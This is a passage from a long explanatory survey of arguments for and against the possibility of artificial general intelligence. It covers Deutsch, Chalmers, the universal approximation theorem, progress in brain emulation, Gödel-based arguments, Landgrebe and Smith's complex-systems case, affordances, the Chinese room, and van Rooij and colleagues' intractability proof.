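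The LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes Deutsch as saying that universality was a guess until he "proved it" in the 1980s. That is stronger than what he claimed in 1985. A proof can show what follows from quantum theory, but not that quantum theory is the final theory of brains or anything else. The post also disputes the claim of "no progress", citing the development of methods for reasoning with probabilities, including some neural networks.

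Deutsch thinks that the crucial human ability is to create new explanations. According to another LessWrong post, *Creative blocks*, he holds that nobody can specify this ability the way programmers specify every other attribute of a program. The blog post *Aeon Magazine* (2014) attributes the field's failure to two philosophical mistakes, inductivism and behaviourism. Inductivism is the belief that knowledge comes from extrapolating patterns in experience. Behaviourism here means trying to produce a mind by shaping its outputs.

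His example against inductivism is the calendar. For decades, every year he saw on a calendar began with "19". Then the years began with "20", and he wasn't surprised, because he understood how calendars work. An inductivist could reply that a good learner would extrapolate from all the other numbers he had seen roll over from 99 to 100. That reply works for the calendar, but it's less clear whether it works for a new scientific theory.

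The essay therefore argues from physics that AGI is possible, and separately, from a theory of knowledge, that existing methods weren't leading there. Either argument could be right without the other. LLMs came later, but they are trained to predict text from text, so the complaint about inductivism seems to apply to them.

More recently, Deutsch has added a requirement that isn't in the working definition. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his reply to a test for AGI proposed by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Deutsch thinks nobody can test for AGI the way they test software, and that human thinking is mainly about choosing one's motivations. A system that could do any mental task it was given, but never chose its own tasks, would be an AGI under the working definition but apparently not under his.

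### Chalmers's argument from emulation

Chalmers argues that human-level AI will exist before long, which is a much stronger claim than that it could exist. He defines "AI" as a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" as within centuries.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
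4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Calling the brain a machine means that, like a heart or a kidney, it consists of parts that behave and interact according to laws. Emulating it means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using a capacity they have. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, as when people lose interest in building AI or governments ban it. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters more likely. He doesn't count every obstacle as a defeater, because the conclusion would then mean only that AI will arrive unless something prevents it. If emulation proved too difficult, for example, premise 2 would be false and the argument would fail.

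Each premise has well-known opponents. The philosopher J. R. Lucas denied premise 1, and the physicist Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus doubted that a computer could emulate human thought. Chalmers points out that an AI needn't be an ordinary computer. Penrose thinks the brain relies on non-algorithmic quantum processes, but that wouldn't rule out building a device that uses the same processes. John Searle and Block objected to premise 3, arguing that an emulation might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection in his argument by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone.

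The argument is meant to establish the fourth step of the ladder, feasibility, and even the fifth, with a very loose deadline. Its weak point is premise 2. Chalmers supports this premise partly by saying that computers can simulate the smallest physical processes to any desired accuracy. That claim is close to Deutsch's principle, and it shows only that an emulation is possible given enough resources. To conclude that people will be able to build one, he relies on the general progress of science, which he thinks shows no sign of a limit. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject this inference because they think nobody can obtain the mathematical models of the brain that an emulation needs.

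### Chalmers's argument from evolution

Chalmers's second argument doesn't require anyone to copy a brain.

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did that, then we can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Evolution is unplanned. Random variation made animals slightly different, and those that coped better left more offspring. Chalmers reasons that if such a process could produce intelligence, people, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster.

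Evolution's success may be weak evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce. Even if intelligent life appeared on only one suitable planet in a trillion, everyone asking the question would live on a planet where evolution had succeeded. People on Earth would therefore see that success whether intelligence evolves easily or almost never.

Other species offer some evidence that human intelligence didn't evolve purely by luck. Crows and octopuses are good at solving problems, although their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago, so some of the steps towards intelligence have happened more than once. But neither has reached human-level intelligence, and the last steps towards it may have been the unlikely ones.

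If human intelligence evolved by luck, that would weaken only premise 2. Even if evolution needed a trillion planets to produce one human brain, the brain exists, so the first argument in this section still works.

In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat over one half. He admitted that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and his arguments don't show which one will succeed. Besides emulation and artificial evolution, he mentioned machine learning and direct programming, though he doubted that direct programming would work.

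### The universal approximation theorem

Supporters of neural networks sometimes offer a mathematical reason to think that a network could be an AGI:

1. What an intelligent person does in a limited situation is, near enough, a continuous function from what they perceive to how they respond.
2. A large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function.
3. Therefore some neural network responds almost exactly as an intelligent person would.

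Premise 2 is the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko and others proved versions of it in 1989. Take a continuous function f whose inputs are lists of numbers from a closed and bounded region. Choose any error ε greater than zero, however small, and any continuous function σ that isn't a polynomial, such as the smooth curve used in backpropagation. Then there is some number N of hidden units, with weights w_j, b_j and v_j, for which

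|f(x) − Σ v_j σ(w_j · x + b_j)| < ε, summing over j = 1 to N,

for every input x in the region.

It is easy to see why with one input. If the weights are large, a hidden unit's output rises steeply from 0 to 1 at a chosen point, like a step. Enough small steps of different heights form a staircase that stays close to any continuous curve. If the input runs from 0 to 1 and the curve's slope is never more than 1, 50 steps are enough to keep the error to about 0.01.

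The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training has to find them. The proof can use the function f itself to choose the weights, whereas a training program has only examples. Different functions can fit the same examples, as with the series 2, 4, 6, 8. A network can approximate any of them, and the theorem doesn't determine which one training will produce.

The search for weights can also fail when there are plenty of examples. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that, even for a network of three threshold units, deciding whether any weights fit a set of examples is NP-complete. As with the courier's shortest round, no known method is fast in every case. This result concerns the worst case, and engineers do train enormous networks successfully, though they know this from experience rather than from the approximation theorem.

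The theorem also sets no limit on how large the network may need to be. Dividing each input into 50 intervals produces 50 cells for one input, but 50¹⁰⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁷⁰, for 100 inputs. Networks can be much smaller when a function has useful structure, as most functions that people care about probably do, but the theorem doesn't identify those functions.

This kind of approximation isn't special to neural networks either. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, but that isn't evidence that polynomials can become intelligent. The neural network theorem removes one possible objection, that no network of this kind, however large, can represent the right function. That places it on the ladder's first step. It doesn't show that anyone could build the network, let alone train it.

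### How far emulation has got

Brain emulation is a good way to measure the gap between what is possible in principle and what is feasible, because the goal is definite and researchers can count neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "simulation" more narrowly than Deutsch did, to contrast it with emulation. In the report, a simulation reproduces a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes as the original, at a chosen level of detail. In its example, an LLM trained on somebody's diary would probably invent a plausible answer if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary. An emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

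To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring (a connectome), recordings of its neurons' activity, and a computer model that fits both. The table summarises the progress that Zanichelli and colleagues describe in five species.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring map | Recordings of single neurons | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About 300 | Complete | About half the neurons | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
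| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain | Some eye and swimming responses |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | About a million neurons | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Tiny areas, in patients | Human-scale runs with guessed wiring |

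The fruit fly's brain is the largest with a complete map. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses (the connections between neurons) in one adult female fly. A human brain has about 620,000 times as many neurons.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a working model. Each artificial neuron has a voltage v, which changes according to

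dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / T

where v_rest is the resting voltage, T sets how quickly the neuron drifts back to it, and g is the input from other neurons. When a neuron's voltage reaches a threshold, it fires. That raises or lowers g in the neurons it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them, and g then fades away. Whether it goes up or down depends on the chemical that the first neuron probably releases. Shiu and colleagues took every number from earlier work except one, the strength of a single synapse.

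They then switched on the neurons that detect sugar. The activity spread through the model and reached the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, the tube it feeds through. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only one run out of 100 after they shuffled the connection strengths at random. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons, then thought to attract flies to food, would discourage feeding, and an experiment with live flies confirmed it.

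Experiments agreed with 91% of the model's 164 testable predictions. That is less impressive than it sounds, because 106 of the predictions were about whether activating a type of neuron would extend the proboscis. Usually it doesn't, so always answering "no" would have been right 87% of the time. The model did better, identifying 10 of the 14 types that do extend it, with one false alarm. It was right on about 84% of the other 58 predictions, which is good for a model with one adjustable number.

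The virtual fly brain is still far from being a fly. Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that most of it was silent during the feeding test and that the model doesn't fly, learn or sing to a mate. It has no hunger or neuropeptides, the signalling molecules that can change how whole circuits behave. Its neurons fire only when stimulated, so neurons that work by quietening others have no background activity to suppress, and some of the model's wrong predictions involved such neurons.

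Many of these gaps come from what a wiring map leaves out. Electron microscopes show where two neurons meet, but they reveal little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly one affects the other. Researchers can't yet reliably infer what a neuron does from its shape and connections. No one has faithfully emulated even the roundworm, which has only about 300 neurons and whose wiring was published in 1986. Schons attributes this partly to the difficulty of recording from a moving worm.

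Computing power is a smaller problem. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The simulation didn't reproduce any particular person's brain, because the researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single neurons and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the synapses it should have had.

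Mapping the real wiring of a human brain would be very expensive now. Tracing and checking a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At $100 each, 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Prices may fall a long way. The Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost more than $7 billion, but Schons thinks new methods could do it in about five years for $100 million. A map of a human brain would still need to be combined with recordings of neural activity, and no known method can record every neuron in a living human brain.

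In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reported an estimate of three to eight years for full emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish larva, and "likely a few decades" for a human brain. These estimates come from people who work on emulation and hope to attract money and recruits to it. On the website for the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, co-author Shiu also declares a stake in the company Eon Systems. Even so, nobody in the field claims that a human emulation is close.

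AGI might come sooner by a route other than brain emulation, just as aeroplanes fly without copying a bird's feathers and muscles. An emulation would have to reproduce how one particular brain produces intelligence, including details that may have nothing to do with intelligence, and nobody yet knows which details those are.

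## Does any argument rule out every route to AGI?

To show that no machine can be an AGI, a critic must identify a property that every machine has and that rules out general intelligence, as the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion. People must lack this property, since they are generally intelligent. Philosophers, mathematicians and biologists have proposed several candidates.

### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

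Lucas argued in 1961 that formal rules limit computers in a way they don't limit people, and Penrose developed the idea in his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*. Both relied on a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

A formal system is a list of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, so exact that a computer could apply them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence".

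If F proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof is mechanical and Gödel showed that basic arithmetic can express the check. That contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it can't prove G, and G is true because this is what G states.

The argument against machine minds then goes as follows:

1. Suppose a person's mathematical reasoning is equivalent to a computer program. Then everything the person could ever prove is a theorem of some formal system F.
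2. F is consistent, so it can't prove its sentence G.
3. The person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So the person can establish something that F can't, which contradicts the supposition.
5. The same reasoning works for any other program, so no program is equivalent to a human mind.

The argument covers every computer only if step 3 holds for every formal system. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, calls this premise problematic. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove this conditional too. A person does better than F only by knowing that F is consistent.

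Most mathematicians would claim to know that a small system, such as ordinary arithmetic, is free of contradictions. But F is supposed to contain everything a human could ever prove. Nobody has seen such a system written down, and nobody could be sure at a glance that it had no contradictions. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms that he thought were plainly true, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction that followed from them. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded that a person might be a machine but be unable to find out which one.

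People have blind spots of the same kind. One example is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", adapted from a 1962 reply by the philosopher C. H. Whiteley. Other people can see that it is true, while Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself, but that doesn't make their minds superior to his.

Another reply is that F needn't be consistent. People make mistakes and contradict themselves, so a machine that matched them could do so too, and Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems. A computer can follow its program perfectly and still make mistakes, since the program itself might print "2 + 2 = 5". An LLM computes every token exactly as its parameters specify, and it still gets some sums wrong. Turing made this point in a 1947 lecture, saying that such theorems leave open how much intelligence a machine might show if it "makes no pretence at infallibility".

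Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, so we should consider only the conclusions they would stand by after careful checking. The earlier difficulty remains, because someone would have to know that all those conclusions are consistent with one another.

Even if the argument worked, it would apply only to computers, and they might still be able to do most of what people do. Simon points out that dealing with the everyday world might require only computation, even if some mathematical insight requires more.

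Many other theorems limit what computers can do. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list more than 40 proven or proposed impossibility results that bear on AI, and the impossibility of AGI is not among them. This is only weak evidence, because they assume from the start that intelligent behaviour is computable. Many of the results concern what anybody can predict, prove or guarantee about a system, and a system can be intelligent without being predictable. The list also predates a 2024 proof by Iris van Rooij and colleagues, which is about learning from data rather than machines in general.

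### Landgrebe, Smith and complex systems

Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and Smith, a philosopher, argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) that AGI is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the argument against its critics. It has four steps:

1. Computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
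2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human body in its natural and social environment.
3. Nobody can obtain a mathematical model of a complex system that is good enough to reproduce its behaviour.
4. Therefore no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

In the technical sense used here, a complex system, such as the weather or an animal, is one in which energy keeps flowing in, the parts and their functions change, the boundary with the environment shifts, and tiny differences can grow into large ones. A mechanical clock may be complicated, but it isn't complex in this sense, because a few equations describe what it does. Step 3 extends the argument to every machine because it covers every model anyone could ever build, whether by hand or by training a neural network.

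The formal core of their case for step 3 is that complex systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories at a single moment:

lim (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X], as T goes to infinity

They illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. These factors average 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins and loses equally often loses 10% of their wealth every two rounds (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9), or about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.95). The table shows what happens to a stake of $100.

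| Rounds | Average over all possible players | Player with equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | About $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, about 86% of players have less than they started with. A few enormous winners pull up the average, so it is a poor guide to what will happen to any one player.

Machine learning also relies on averages. A small average error on the training examples is a reason to expect good performance on later cases if they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition because situations keep arising that the training data didn't represent, so a low training error doesn't guarantee good performance later.

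The gamble is an odd illustration, though, because it is easy to model. A few lines of code can simulate it, and since the odds are the same in every round, a program could learn them from the first thousand rounds and be right about the rest. So a process can be non-ergodic without its rules ever changing. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example doesn't carry over to real complex systems, which lack this regularity. They may well be right, but then non-ergodicity alone doesn't make those systems impossible to model, and they need some other proof that nothing could model them well enough.

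The lack of a guarantee is also a problem for people, who have only the past to learn from. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond suitably to a new situation with no preparation, and this ability is what they mean by intelligence. Simon doubts that people are that good at it. Nobody can tell whether it will rain on a particular street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so people pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. People don't cope with a complex world if coping means doing as well as somebody with an adequate model of it, and if coping means getting by with rules of thumb, a computer can have those too.

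According to the "good regulator" theorem, the simplest of the best possible controllers of a system must in effect contain a model of that system. This gives Landgrebe and Smith's argument little support because, as Brcic and Yampolskiy note, the theorem applies to optimal control, and a controller can be good enough without being optimal.

### Their answer to Deutsch's principle

Deutsch's principle, that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, appears to contradict step 3. Landgrebe and Smith reply that it is a conjecture and that modern physics doesn't support it. More importantly, they think it would make no difference if it were true, because simulating a brain would require the right equations and the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They claim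 that nobody can get all this, not that a complex system would be uncomputable if somebody had it.

Their argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that Deutsch's principle shows how to build an AGI, but it also makes their claim weaker than it first appears. "Mathematically impossible" sounds like the first step of the ladder, but the "in-practice unobtainability" of models concerns feasibility, the fourth step. A brain simulation that physics allows is possible in principle, even if nobody can set it up.

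They add that even an exact simulation of one brain could not forecast an open environment, because it would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system. But the original brain can't forecast its environment either. If the simulation were connected to a camera and robot hands and coped as well as the original brain, it would be an AGI under the working definition.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that no machine will ever achieve AGI, but they accept that flawed benchmarks don't show this. They call their own claim "modal and universal", whereas the failures of benchmarks, such as the faulty problems that OpenAI found in a popular programming test, are "contingent and particular". In their view, bad benchmarks only weaken the evidence that current systems are generally intelligent. They still expect that tests made of constantly renewed, unfamiliar material will provide evidence that machines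 won't become intelligent. By their own reasoning, however, failure on such a test would be evidence only about the machines that took it.

### Does an AGI have to copy the brain?

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) reviews the book and disputes its claim that human-level intelligence can be engineered only by emulating the human "neurocognitive system" in software. Rapaport is a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works. He thinks the goal is a system that does the same job as the brain, possibly by a different method, just as halving and doubling gives the same answer as long multiplication. Human intelligence also varies widely, and an AGI would only have to fall within that range.

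Rapaport also distinguishes two meanings of "cannot". Turing showed that a general method for identifying programs that run forever would lead to a contradiction. For complex systems, Rapaport finds only the weaker claim that no *known* mathematics can model them. Landgrebe and Smith accept that mathematicians will find new kinds of models, but they think the necessary breakthrough is impossible, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg in support. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. Their book compares AGI to a perpetual-motion machine, but the case against perpetual motion rests on a law of physics, not just on the opinions of eminent physicists.

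An incomplete model may be enough for an AGI. Rapaport gives the example of a balloonist, who can fly without calculating the motion of every atom of gas in the balloon and would find that information distracting. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and Rapaport thinks the total number of serious accidents is a better standard.

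They have replied that they never asked for perfection, and that nobody knows how to emulate intelligence at *any* level of accuracy, not even the intelligence of a parrot looking for food. This may be a fair description of the present, but it is again a claim about what people now know.

Simon compares the brain to a hurricane. Nobody can predict which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but a computer can simulate a typical one. Similarly, chaos in the brain might make it impossible to predict what a particular person will decide, but that wouldn't prevent anyone from building a system with human-level intelligence. Such a system might think in a recognisably different way from people and still be intelligent, just as the drum machines of the 1980s made music without reproducing the fine timing of a human drummer.

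### Evolution had no model

Step 1 of Landgrebe and Smith's argument seems true if it means only that mathematics can describe whatever a computer does. But to connect it with step 3, they must assume that a computer can reproduce intelligence only by running a model of the system that already has it. A chess program is a piece of mathematics, but it doesn't model a grandmaster's brain.

Evolution produced human intelligence without a model of anything. Engineers need a measure of success to train a neural network, but they don't need a model of a brain.

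In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that AGI is impossible because it would require mastery of human dialogue. They held that no program can master dialogue because it can't be modelled mathematically, partly because conversation varies too much for anybody to collect enough training data. LLMs have since learned to converse about almost any subject, well enough that judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in most of its trials. LLMs still don't master dialogue "in its full generality", the standard Landgrebe and Smith set, but engineers got much further without an adequate model of dialogue than the argument would lead one to expect.

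Landgrebe and Smith would probably answer that evolution is no precedent for engineering. Evolution was itself a complex system, in which vast numbers of organisms and environments changed one another over billions of years, and nobody can model or repeat that process. An engineer has to decide what a machine should do and make sure it does so, and they think this requires a model that predicts the machine's behaviour. They would add that training produces only a very long equation, which captures the regular patterns in its data but fails on anything really new.

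The point about repeating evolution has some force, since nobody knows how lucky evolution was or how much searching it would take to match it. But it concerns how hard it would be to reach AGI that way, not whether AGI is possible. The point about long equations with fixed parameters applies to today's LLMs, and it would have to be extended to machines that keep learning. Engineers also build things whose behaviour they can't predict. Simon mentions the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Despite these simple rules, there is no general way to find out what a pattern will eventually do except by running it.

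An argument against AGI may also succeed only by definition. Landgrebe and Smith treat every machine as a "logic system", one whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. Suppose somebody evolved a device in a laboratory that could do any human job, but no equations could capture its behaviour. It would not be a machine in their sense, so their conclusion that no machine can be an AGI would still be true. But most people who had wondered whether AGI was possible would conclude that it is.

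### Uses that nobody can list

The computer scientist Roli and the biologists Jaeger and Kauffman base their argument on how living things use their surroundings. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the word "affordance" for what an object allows a particular creature to do. *Computational models of affordance for robotics* (Renaudo, Zech and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a coffee mug, which a person can drink from, a rodent can hide behind and an insect can land on.

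In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that general intelligence requires finding and exploiting new affordances. A screwdriver, for instance, can also open a tin of paint, prop up a window or stake a tomato plant, and nobody could list all its other uses, because they depend on what else is around and what somebody wants. They conclude that no algorithm can deal with affordances and that only organisms can.

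If Roli and colleagues are right, their conclusion covers every system equivalent to a universal Turing machine, including robots, LLMs, LeCun's alternative and almost everything else AI companies are working on. It doesn't cover an artificial organism or a brain grown from living cells, so it isn't an argument against all machines. They also accept that computers may come to have "quite impressive and general abilities" without being true AGIs.

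Their argument depends on the premise that an algorithm can't handle possibilities that nobody can list in advance, which isn't true in general. Nobody can list all the prime numbers, because they never end, but a short program can always find the next one. A defender could reply that a rule determines which numbers are prime, whereas no rule leads from driving screws to opening paint tins. But any use anyone can describe is a finite string of words, and a program can generate every such string in turn. The difficulty is recognising the few good ideas among the nonsense, which a program might learn to do from experience or by trying things out.

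Some programs already find uses that their makers didn't foresee. In 2019, OpenAI trained simulated players to play hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps. Some of the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it over to the hiders' walls to get past them, which the researchers hadn't known was possible. Roli and colleagues could object that the simulation had fixed laws and a fixed set of moves, so the trick was in a sense already in the program. But a robot acts in the same open world as an animal. *Emergence of Organisms* describes a hypothetical floor-sweeping robot that hits an obstacle and gets a dent, which happens to fit some bumps in the floor and helps it reach its charging socket sooner. No engineer planned the dent, but a robot that kept track of which routes were quickest could learn to use it.

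Roboticists who work on affordances mostly assume that machines can learn them. *Building an Affordances Map With Interactive Perception* starts from the same observation as Roli and colleagues, that engineers can't anticipate everything in an open environment, and takes it as a reason to let robots explore and learn for themselves. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* proposes a robot that would discover new uses for objects from its memories of handling them, and assumes that such insights "must be computable". This proposal and its assumption don't show that a machine could match human inventiveness, and neither does a robot that learns a few uses, but Roli and colleagues need to show that no machine could.

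They also argue that a general intelligence has to choose its own goals, and so has to want something. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that living things can do this because they make themselves. An organism must constantly rebuild its own body, so it has needs, and these give it goals. This may be a real difference between organisms and present computers, but the working definition doesn't require an AGI to have goals of its own.

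Roli and colleagues write that an algorithm's outputs depend entirely on its inputs and that none of its actions come from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter on *Thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a LessWrong post about the article, objects that an LLM's parameters are such a history because training produced them. That seems right, although an LLM, unlike an organism, doesn't use this history to keep itself in existence.

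### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room argument concerns whether a computer can understand, not what it can do, though people often cite it as proof that computers can't be intelligent. In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions, he follows the rules, and the answers he passes out are as good as a native speaker's. Since the man understands none of it, Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Philosophers still argue about this, and many reply that the whole room understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. But the story assumes that the answers are perfect. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, accordingly uses it to represent the view that a system could pass Turing's conversational test without being intelligent.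 Searle also thought that some machines can understand, since he counted our own bodies and brains as machines. Landgrebe and Smith say their argument goes further than Searle's, because they deny that a computer could ever produce the answers.

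## Has it been proved that AGI cannot be learned from data?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating human-like or human-level cognition by machine learning is "intrinsically computationally intractable". The proof is meant to cover every learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. Its conclusion is broader than the claim that LLMs can't become AGI, but narrower than the claim that no machine can. It belongs in the middle row of the table of impossibility claims, under "Intractable".

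They don't say that AGI is impossible in principle. They complain that the AI field has slid from the idea that computation could explain the mind to the promise that engineers will soon build one. They object that "not everything that is possible in principle is possible in practice", and quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

### How to prove that a problem is hard

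To show that every possible method for solving a problem is slow, computer scientists usually use a reduction, because nobody can examine all the methods. A reduction is a way of solving one problem using a method for another.

Suppose somebody has a machine that squares numbers quickly. It can also be used to multiply, because

a × b = ((a + b)² − a² − b²) / 2

For 13 × 24, the machine squares 37, 13 and 24, which gives (1,369 − 169 − 576) / 2 = 312. So if a mathematician proved that no machine can multiply quickly, that would also prove that no machine can square quickly. Both are in fact easy, but the same reasoning applies to hard problems. The argument applies only to a machine that can square any number. A machine that squares only numbers below 20 can't be used to compute 13 × 24 this way, so a proof that multiplication is slow wouldn't rule out a fast machine of this kind.

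The hard problem in a reduction is often "NP-hard". NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which anyone can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". For example, it may be difficult to find out whether a courier can visit 25 addresses within 100 kilometres, but it is easy to check a proposed route. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, which is written P ≠ NP. Van Rooij and colleagues use "intractable" to mean NP-hard, so their conclusion depends on a version of the conjecture that also rules out fast methods that use random choices.

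### Dr Ingenia's problem

The proof is about a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Van Rooij and colleagues make the job as easy as they can. The data contain no errors or bias, and Ingenia can get more at any time and use any present or future learning method, all free of charge. They also assume that human thought is a form of computation, which guarantees that a suitable program exists.

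They call the task AI-by-Learning. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, which they represent as a string of n zeros and ones. Situations turn up as often as they do in the data.
- A(s) is what the program does in that situation.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a person might show in situation s. A program that picked behaviours at random would therefore be human-like with probability |B_s| / |B|.
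- ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat chance. It can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. They call such a margin "non-negligible".

If 4 out of 16 possible behaviours are human-like, for example, random choice succeeds 25% of the time. If situations are 1,000 digits long and the margin is 1/n, Ingenia's program needs to succeed only 25.1% of the time. The learning method only has to produce such a program with probability δ(n), which can also be as small as 1/n.

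The standard is deliberately this low. If even Ingenia's task is intractable, the reasoning goes, then real engineers, who have messy data and want much more than 25.1%, must face a task at least as hard.

### Perfect-vs-Chance

The known hard problem in the proof has nothing to do with people. A solver receives pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n digits and y is a single digit, all zeros and ones. It can ask for as many pairs as it has time to read. It also receives a number k and a promise that one of two things is true:

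- Perfect: some efficient program of length k or less predicts y from x every time.
- Chance: no program of length k or less predicts y with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

The solver has to indicate which. In the chance case, the margin is tiny, about one in three billion for n = 1,000 and c = 1/2.

The solver could easily tell perfect prediction from guesswork if it had the right program to test, but it has only the pairs. If each y is one digit of an encrypted version of x, a short program containing the key predicts it perfectly, though the digits may look random to anyone without the key. Trying every program of up to 100 binary digits would mean testing about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard.

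Now suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method that solves AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues use it to build a fast solver for Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Run the learning method on the pairs, treating each x as a situation and each y as the human response, with K set to k.
2. Test the resulting program on new pairs.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats chance, and "chance" if it doesn't.

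In the chance case, no program of the permitted length can beat guessing by a non-negligible margin, so the learning method can't have found one. In the perfect case, a good program exists, and the method will find one at least slightly better than guessing if it is run enough times. If only 1% of runs produce such a program, and it is right 51% of the time, the probability that 500 runs all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%, and 250,000 new pairs per test are plenty to distinguish 51% from 50%.

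All these steps are fast if the learning method is fast. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for an NP-hard problem, which would contradict the conjecture. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes from its proof that any AI companies produce in the next few decades or so will be a "decoy", which may look human-like in casual tests but will go wrong in exponentially many situations. It also argues that learning language, reasoning and perception separately and then combining them would not help. If engineers could do all that with a feasible amount of computation, they would have a tractable way to build the whole, which the proof rules out.

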